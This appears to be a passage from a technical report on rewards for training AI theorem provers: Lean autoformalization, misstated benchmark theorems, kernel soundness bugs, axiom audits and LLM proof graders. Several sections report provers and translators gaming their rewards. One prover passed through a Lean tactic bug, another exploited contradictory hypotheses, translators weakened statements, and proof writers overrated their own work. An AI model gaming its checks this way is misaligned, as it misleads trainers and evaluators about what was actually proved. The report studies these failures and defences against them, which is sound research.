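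In these experiments, the models wrote both the prose and the Lean code. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested translation on proofs written by people in *LeanSide*. They built a system that gives students feedback on written proofs and used it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of one. Language models split the proof into small claims, write each claim as a Lean lemma and try to prove it. If every lemma passes, another component tries to combine them into a proof of the theorem.

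Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. They judged that 56 were fully correct, 57 contained an error, and 24 were correct so far but incomplete. The system rejected 15 of the 56 correct proofs (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. It rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. If it rejected all 81 of those, about 16% of its rejections (15 of 96) were of correct proofs.

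The system did much better on single steps, rejecting only 4% of the correct ones it had translated faithfully. But the proofs averaged more than eight steps, and one mistaken rejection fails the whole proof.

Guo and colleagues found two main causes for these rejections. One was the prover, which relied on fast language models and a library of lemmas prepared for the expected solutions. If a student used an unusual but valid approach, the library often lacked the lemmas the prover needed. A reward with this weakness would discourage a model from trying original approaches.

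The other cause was missing type information. A student might write P = UΣV without saying that these are matrices or giving their sizes. A teacher in a linear algebra course would know, but the translator sometimes declared them as real numbers, and the proof failed.

The model that translated the students' proofs into Lean also corrected some of their mistakes. Suppose a student forgets to transpose a matrix, so the sizes no longer match and the product doesn't exist. The student's claim can't be written in Lean, because the expression breaks Lean's type rules. The model kept revising its code until Lean accepted the statement, which corrected the student's mistake. This happened in 12 cases, although the instructions told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

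Such a repair is harmless or even useful to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but in training it means a written proof with a mistake can earn the reward for a correct one. The calculation above is therefore optimistic in assuming that no wrong proof passes.

### Translating whole proofs

Most research on autoformalization has dealt with translating theorem statements, since a prover can then search for its own proof. To check a written proof, a system has to translate the argument too. In *ProofBridge*, Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate a theorem and its proof together.

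The method starts by searching for similar Lean proofs. One network turns a written proof into a list of 512 numbers, and another does the same for a Lean proof, using the goals that appear as Lean runs each tactic. Training on about 35,000 pairs brings the two lists close together when the proofs match. Given a new written proof, the system can then find the five Lean proofs whose lists are closest to that proof's list.

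A small version of Kimina-Prover, with 1.7 billion parameters, translates the written proof into Lean, using these five examples. Lean checks the code, and a language model judges whether the formal theorem matches the original. If either check fails, Kimina-Prover tries again with the feedback, up to five times.

Jana and colleagues tested this on 244 miniF2F problems with written proofs. They counted a theorem as correctly translated only if Gemini-2.5-Pro could prove in Lean that it was equivalent to a reference version. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one success in 32 attempts.

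| System | Proof passes Lean | Passes and states the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B, no examples | 75.0 | 40.2 |
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B, five random examples | 93.9 | 31.6 |
| One model for the statement, another for the proof | 59.4 | 43.4 |
| ProofBridge without repair | 89.8 | 55.3 |
| ProofBridge | 95.5 | 62.7 |

With one attempt per problem, ProofBridge produced a translation that passed Lean's check for 32.8% of the problems. For 16.4% of the problems, the translation passed and also stated the right theorem. Two systems designed to translate only theorem statements scored 0 on both measures because they leave `sorry` in place of the proof.

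The random examples taught Kimina-Prover to write code that passes, but more of that code proved the wrong theorem. Lean cannot detect this problem, which the next section covers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a translator turns a claim about infinitely many odd numbers into one about infinitely many primes.

Even the stricter measure in the last column compares only the theorems, so a translator could ignore the written argument, find its own proof and still get a perfect score. Jana and colleagues also used Gemini to write the training data's prose from existing Lean proofs, so that prose is probably closer to Lean than what a mathematician or a student would write.

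### Research papers in 2026

Language models can now translate research mathematics into Lean, a task that could reasonably be thought out of reach until recently. Taylor (2026) gives an example in *Lean for the working mathematician*. In February 2026, a colleague suggested that language models could translate their papers into Lean, and within a month two of their joint papers were done. Taylor had attended about ten hours of classes on Lean and says that this was enough to check the formal statements.

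More than a dozen other mathematicians in Taylor's field have since done the same. In February, the work was difficult and the code was very poor, but the work is now much easier and the code much better. The guide by Liehr and colleagues now provides a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own results and those in Mathlib.

That condition excludes many papers, because research builds on earlier research that nobody has formalized. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that works around this by treating earlier published results as axioms and checking only a paper's own contribution, much as a referee would. It produced Lean proofs of the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Two of the proofs needed no extra axioms. The system also found a gap in a published proof, so at least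 one of its failures was due to the mathematics.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) extracts the definitions and results from a paper's PDF, maps how they depend on each other, and assigns translation, proving and checking to different agents. Its developers tested it on 20 optimization papers.

The largest project so far is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days. This version has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. People set some priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the statement of the theorem.

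Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalize a newer proof of the theorem, checked the result for Anthropic. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, he says he tried to compile the code on an ordinary machine and very quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. *FLT* (2026), an earlier post on the blog, reports that compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

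Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so the result could add little to his confidence. He was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of the literature from start to finish in 11 days, and he now expects machines to translate new research as it appears.

The project also shows how easily translation errors arise, even when the original mathematics is sound. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes several false statements that the agents caught before trying to prove them. In one case, an agent approved a lemma about maps between objects with a group structure, but the lemma did not require the maps to respect that structure. Another agent objected, and the first found that part of the lemma was false as written.

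The finished Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't follow its sources step by step. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the code with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results cover only the special case that the theorem requires, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical errors in the parts examined. The code proves the theorem, but it doesn't confirm every result in the papers as originally stated.

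### What translation would cost in training

Lean still cannot check proofs written in prose, so trainers who want to use it to reward such proofs have to pay to have every sample translated. In the Fermat project, checking took little compute compared with the rest of the work. A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or at most about 70 seconds of one core's time for each of the 29,511 theorems.

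Writing the code, including planning and reviewing, took about six billion tokens of model output. That is roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, about six times the maximum proof length in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training. Smaller projects can take far less computation and time. Anthropic's researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, about sums of three primes, in three days with three consumer subscriptions to Claude.

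Even three days is a long time to wait for a reward. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training used 8,192 proofs per step. If those proofs were in prose and each needed 32 translations, as in ProofBridge's best results, one step would require 262,144 translations, not counting repairs. ProofBridge's results were for competition problems, and even with 32 translations each, more than a third of the problems had no correct one.

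Translations can also stop working when Lean or Mathlib changes. Upgrading the Fermat project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, required changes to 26% of its proof files. A trainer can avoid this by staying on one version, but then the model learns library names that may not exist in later versions.

The successes of 2026 mostly started from proofs that experts already believed, so it made sense to keep trying if the first translation failed. A trainer doesn't know whether a sampled proof is correct, and has to decide when to stop trying and give the proof a reward of 0. Stopping early rejects more correct proofs, while continuing takes more compute and gives a capable translator time to replace a bad argument with a good one of its own.

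Some systems translate a proof one step at a time, which makes it harder for the translator to replace the whole argument. The translator must still interpret each step.

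## When a pass does not show that the intended theorem was proved

Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement. If a translator writes a statement that means something different from the source text, Lean will still accept a valid proof of it.

### How a formal statement can go wrong

In his November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. With the variables in a different order, it reads:

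```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, so a model that tried would get a reward of 0 every time, even for a perfect translation of Wiles's argument. Requiring a and b to be positive would fix the statement.

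A misstatement can also make an open problem trivial. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this on purpose with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is a simple misstatement of the same kind:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (h : n ≥ 6) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
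  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

Subtraction in ℕ stops at 0, so p + q − n = 0 means only that p + q is at most n. The primes p = q = 3 satisfy this for every n from 6 up. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6.

Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Lean often returns 0 where ordinary mathematics has no answer or a negative one. Truncated subtraction and division by zero each fit on one line, and so does another common problem, contradictory hypotheses:

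```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : 1 = 2 := by omega
```

The keyword `example` introduces a theorem without a name. The hypotheses in the last line require x to be both negative and positive, which is impossible, so any statement follows from them, including 1 = 2.

Published problems contain the same mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one where the task is to find when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, but 4 − 24 is 0 in ℕ, so the expression equals 180. In another, the task is to find the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but division in ℕ rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n becomes 9.

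One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerned an endless repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version included the hypothesis that no number below N is a period. But 0 counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 letters changes nothing, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the Lean version.

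Translators also leave things out. A 1983 IMO problem is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. A ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a certain kind of normal subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so it can be proved by taking p = 1 and the trivial subgroup.

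### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. These benchmarks exist in many corrected and uncorrected versions, and the audit covered 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total.

Some programs search Lean statements for suspicious patterns. When one finds a subtraction a − b in ℕ, for instance, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and gives a warning if it can't. Others test small numbers as counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

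The search produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. The most common warnings concerned possible division by zero (1,518) and truncated subtraction in ℕ (796). Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 findings by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

The same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark, so the totals are not error rates. More than half of the proven findings (208 of 398) came from ProverBench, where 199 findings involved problem files that assumed a fact without proof. A prover can cite such a fact as if it were a known theorem. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven findings in 5,560 problems.

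Errors in a benchmark can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were unprovable as stated and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. A score that included the originals would have counted them as failures of the provers.

In ProofNet, by contrast, some statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they came from, and the provers' scores fell when people repaired them. A benchmark can contain both errors that make problems easier and errors that make them harder. Their effects on the overall score partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the problems are stated correctly.

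Even careful readers can misjudge a statement. One of the audit's main examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the textbook's condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds in every vector space, because every subspace has a complement, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly write that the theorem needs the condition.

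One test measured whether language models could find unfaithful Lean statements. The models read 92 problems in ordinary language and in Lean, and answered six questions about each problem, one for each kind of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real.

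The test is strict, because it counts a false alarm when a model notices a real error but puts it under the wrong heading. Newer models may also do better. But with results like these, a trainer who discarded every flagged statement would lose many faithful ones.

### Errors that provers find

A surprisingly easy proof sometimes reveals that a theorem was misstated. The Aristotle system proved a Lean version of problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection of open questions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Similar work on the collection uncovered a statement in which m ≠ 0 should have been n ≠ 0.

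A wrong formal statement is easy to notice when it gives a famous problem a trivial proof, but harder to spot when the proof is long, and there are now many long proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated papers that solve hundreds of open problems, many of them with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

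According to Buzzard on Xena, nobody had run such tests systematically a month after the release, though he saw no reason to expect them to fail. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the translations were complete.

His example is a paper that proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Formalizing that corollary is an achievement, but the result in the paper's title has not been checked in Lean.

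When a theorem is in an area that Mathlib doesn't cover, somebody has to read a lot of code to know what the statement means. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

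He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a random slip in a definition would probably make such a theorem false, and then no proof would pass. A proof is weaker evidence against slips that make a theorem easier to prove, like the truncated subtraction in the Goldbach example.

Even when the Lean statement is faithful, a pass doesn't show that the written proof is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking it does not verify the written argument.

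The same paper proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so no translator can be faithful to every possible text. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics.

### Training on misstated theorems

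The effect of a misstated theorem on training depends on the type of error.

A false statement mostly wastes computation, because GRPO provides no training signal when every proof attempt fails. AlphaProof can disprove such a statement and stop training on it.

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the model gets a reward for finding the contradiction. The proof is valid, but a model that sees many such problems learns to look for mistakes in the question, which won't help with well-stated problems.

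A proof of a weakened statement is valid, so training on it rewards correct mathematics, but on an easier problem than the trainers intended. A prover can still become stronger this way, as AlphaProof did with its machine-translated problems.

Difficulty filters like those in the Seed-Prover projects can also remove some bad statements. Dropping problems the model proves too often should remove many that contain an obvious contradiction, and dropping problems it cannot prove should remove the false ones. Neither filter detects a wrong statement that is moderately hard to prove.

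The risk is greater if the model that writes the statement also gets a reward when the proof passes. Suppose a prover succeeds on a faithful translation one time in ten and on a weakened one every time. The weakened translation gets ten times as much reward on average, so training will favour it. The model therefore needs a separate reward for translating faithfully.

### Rewards for faithful translation

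The simplest reward for a translator is 1 if its Lean statement compiles and 0 otherwise. A statement compiles if its syntax is valid and its types are consistent. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem compiles, so the translator also needs a reward that depends on the statement's meaning.

Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, used back-translation. A small model with 2 billion parameters translates a sentence s into Lean, and a second, fixed model translates the Lean code back into a sentence s′. A third network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, e(s) and e(s′), that represents its content. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

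$$r = \cos\big(e(s),\ e(s')\big).$$

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Shebzukhov trained the translator with GRPO, using groups of eight translations. The average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 unseen problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench.

These numbers are evidence of a higher reward, but not necessarily of more faithful translations. The same back-translator produced both the training reward and the test score, so the translator could have learned to suit its quirks. Shebzukhov also found cases where the generated "Lean" looked much like ordinary language and the back-translator repeated the original sentence, which earned a perfect reward regardless of the translation's quality. The reward did not depend on Lean, so a translation could score well without compiling.

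Similarity scores can also miss small differences that matter in mathematics. Buzzard's false statement would probably translate back to "for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". That is close to how many people would state the real theorem, and the missing word "positive" would hardly affect the score.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Lean*, combined back-translation with three other measures in a system called ReLean. The reward is

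$$r = 0.2\,m_s + 0.25\,m_t + 0.35\,m_g + 0.2\,m_c,$$

where

- $m_s$ is the similarity of meaning after back-translation.
- $m_t$ measures how many of the terms in a reference translation also occur in the new one, in the same order.
- $m_g$ measures the overall form. It is higher when fewer changes would turn the new translation into the reference.
- $m_c$ is 1 if the translation compiles and 0 otherwise.

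Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter translator on each measure separately and on all four together. They counted a translation as accurate if it compiled and a language model judged its meaning correct. The table gives percentages for two test sets, ProofNet and the competition-style Lean Workbook.

| Reward | Lean Workbook, compiles | Lean Workbook, accurate | ProofNet, compiles | ProofNet, accurate |
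|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Compiling only | 19.3 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 14.3 |
| Meaning only | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Terms only | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| Overall form only | 24.9 | 24.6 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| All four | 28.3 | 26.6 | 23.1 | 19.2 |

The reward for compiling raised the share of translations that compiled by 3.4 points on Lean Workbook, but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It helped more on ProofNet. The combination did best on both sets, but about three-quarters of its translations on Lean Workbook and four-fifths on ProofNet were still wrong or did not compile.

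Most of the improvement on Lean Workbook seems to come from resemblance to the reference translation. Using the measure of overall form alone gave 24.6%, two points less than the full reward. But the measures of terms and overall form together make up 60% of the reward, and both need a correct reference translation for every training problem, which doesn't exist for the vast majority of mathematics.

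Textual resemblance is also not the same as equivalence. A correct translation can lose points for its style, for example by using b > a where the reference has a < b, although the two mean the same thing. A wrong translation that omits one short condition can lose very few points.

Another weakness is that Fang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict each measure, because this made training steadier. The reward model for compilation picked the better of two translations only about 80% of the time, although Lean could have checked exactly whether each one compiled. A translator might learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

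### Bugs in the checking software

A pass can also be wrong when the formal statement is right. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. Under certain conditions, one tactic could leave a gap in a proof without causing an error or the usual warning, and the kernel never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. Ren and colleagues had described the problem in their own report on the model.

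A model can learn to exploit a bug without anyone teaching it to. A proof that passes because of a bug gets a reward of 1, like any other passing proof, and training reinforces it most strongly when the other attempts at the same theorem fail.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how common such proofs are. They compared sampling independent attempts from an already trained prover with using the same prover in a tree search, which breaks a theorem into steps and makes more attempts at promising plans. They then used Lean to list the axioms each successful proof depended on. A gap appears in this list as a special axiom, even if the file contains no `sorry` and Lean gave no warning.

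These are the numbers of problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved, out of 659 in PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added one real solution and four false ones. With tree search and 128 attempts, 19 of the 44 apparent solutions were false. These counts come from single runs, so the exact share of false solutions is uncertain, but an evaluation without the audit would have greatly overstated the number of real solutions.

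Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover, or on the other three benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The audit supports the weaker conclusion that a prover may exploit a loophole if it happens to find one.

These false proofs never reached the kernel, but in July 2026 the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the Lean "disproof" on July 25. It was produced with the help of AI and contained no `sorry`.

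De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. De Moura calls the bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Triggering the bug required metaprogramming, in this case code that sends definitions directly to the kernel. The elaborator rejects the same definition when a user writes it in the normal way. An ordinary proof made of tactics like `ring` and `linarith` would not have triggered the bug.

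The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an August release note, lists several more faults in the kernel and the software it runs on, some of which OpenAI found with internal models. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault outside the kernel that also let a bogus proof pass.

### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to restrict the axioms a proof may use. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms, and a reward script can reject any proof that depends on others. This check would have caught every false proof in Vamshi and Yang's audit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it for both training and evaluation. They also advise trainers to ban the tactic `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The compiler is a large program, and a bug in it could let a false proof pass.

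A prover could also pass by changing the theorem it has to prove. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, guards against this by checking that the finished theorem matches a trusted reference statement and uses only permitted axioms. Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that any failure of such a tool should count as a kernel bug, which would shock people and be fixed quickly by developers.

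According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), comparator was not affected by a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the next release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the bug behind the Collatz proof worked even with comparator.

Another defence is to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel. The main one is nanoda, written in Rust. Kumar's proof also passed an older version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week before the Lean bug became known.

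In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a sign that independent checkers achieve little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases, saying that OpenAI had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. According to the August release note, nanoda caught two false proofs based on one bug but accepted a false proof based on another.

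Lean has come with four additional kernels since October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One command runs them all on a project in an isolated environment. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that the rules it enforces are consistent if a version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

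A bug in the compiler or the software that con-leche runs on could still cause it to accept a false proof, so Lean also includes a version translated into Rust, which is unlikely to be affected by the same fault. De Moura says the external kernels don't yet scale to projects like Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most proofs in training are much shorter, but with thousands of proofs per step, even a quick second check of each one takes significant time in total.

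Trainers who stay on an old version of Lean keep the known bugs that these repairs fix. Vamshi and Yang's experiments, for example, used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug that helped DeepSeek's prover.

None of these defences can detect a wrong statement. Comparator requires a theorem to match the reference, but the reference may be mistranslated. Karazoupis submitted a proof of the misstated Goldbach conjecture to the online version of comparator, and all six of its kernel checks correctly accepted it, because it is a valid proof of the statement as written.

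### Can a model game the reward?

The phrase "a perfect verifier", used by He et al., suggests that a model can earn the reward only by proving the theorem. This is nearly true when an expert has checked the statement, the script restricts the axioms and rejects metaprogramming, and the software is up to date. In each false or misleading pass above, at least one of these conditions did not hold.

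Up-to-date software protects only against bugs that somebody has found and fixed. When researchers directed OpenAI's models at the kernel, the models found several new bugs within weeks, so a strong prover may be able to do the same. This report has no evidence that a prover has discovered a kernel bug during training. The prover known to have benefited from a bug used a much simpler one, and a list of axioms was enough to expose it.

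The hardest condition to meet is that an expert has checked the statement. Experts can realistically check the few hundred problems in a benchmark, but not millions of machine translations, and the audit shows that even benchmarks often don't meet the condition. If the translated statements are fixed before training, the prover can exploit existing errors but can't add new ones. If a model translates written proofs during training and gets more reward when they pass, it can introduce new errors, which no improvement to the kernel will prevent.

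## Language models that grade written proofs

A language model can read and grade a proof written in ordinary language. Nobody has to translate the proof into Lean, and the grader can give partial credit for a good idea with a small mistake. But the grade is a judgment that can be wrong, and a model in training may learn to write proofs that earn high grades without being correct.

### Training a grader and a proof writer

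In November 2025, DeepSeek published a model that had learned to write proofs in prose from a grader's marks, without Lean. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a scale with three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof.
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details.
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

A proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it cannot score 1.

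The three attempts at a² + b² ≥ 2ab that got 0 from Lean would probably get different marks as written proofs. Attempt A, which has a sign error, would get 0.5, and attempt B, which assumes that a = b, would get 0. Attempt C would get 1, because its only fault was the name of a library theorem, which a written proof doesn't need.

To train the grader, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. The grader, also a language model, then read each scored proof without a reference solution, listed any faults and gave its own score. Its reward was

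$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the grader's. A grader that gave 0.5 to a perfect proof would earn 0.5, and one that gave it 0 would earn nothing.

A grader trained this way earns the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults would lower the reward. The meta-verifier's average score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the grader was trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, part of the improvement may reflect adaptation to how the meta-verifier scores reports.

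The proof writer had to submit a proof together with its own assessment of that proof. Its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. These are the highest rewards possible in each case, with m = 1:

| Grader's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
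|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Shao and colleagues included the self-assessment because the writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. The formula also gives GRPO a training signal when every proof in a group is worthless, since an attempt gets a higher reward if its self-assessment acknowledges the failure. The model then learns to assess its proofs honestly, but not how to prove the theorem.

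As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find in a single reading. Shao and colleagues therefore had the grader read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the readings that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score as its label. If no reading found a real fault, the label was 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human marking. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts, but if every reading missed an error, the grader would learn to accept similar ones.

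### The contest results

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof, so the training had not simply taught it to fool the grader.

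Seed-Prover, which learned from Lean's verdicts, also proved five of the 2025 IMO problems, so both kinds of reward can produce a very strong prover. Both take a lot of compute at this level, and the first round of DeepSeek's search alone requires 4,096 readings per problem. The results don't show how much the half marks contributed, because measuring that would require a comparison with the same model trained only on marks of 0 and 1.

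### Marking schemes and a finer scale

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to use existing models to grade proofs on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7 points. Experts marked 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems, and Ma and colleagues compared the model graders' scores with the experts' scores.

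Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. One problem, from the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving a lemma about such polynomials. A proof with a small gap loses 1 point. A proof with a flawed lemma can get at most 5, and one that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3. Merely stating theorems or checking examples gets no points.

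The scheme helped graders much more than a reference solution did. The table gives the average difference, in points, between the grader's score and the experts' score.

| Information besides the problem and proof | OpenAI's o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.36 |

Without either aid, o3 overscored the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues think this is because the grader has no way to judge partial progress. Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids and takes the median score from five readings, which reduces the average error to 0.93 points.

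They then tested whether scoring proofs on a finer scale than correct or incorrect helps in choosing between them. The model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, experts marked them all, and each grader chose one proof per problem. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points from the experts. The choices of a simple grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. Always choosing the proof the experts marked highest would have averaged 4.62.

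The binary grader's main weakness is that it cannot rank proofs with the same label. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 points or more. On each of the other 15, a perfect binary grader would reject all 16 proofs and have to choose among them at random. GRPO likewise has no basis for ranking the attempts in a group when Lean rejects them all. A grader with eight possible scores can still rank a 4-point proof above a 0-point one.

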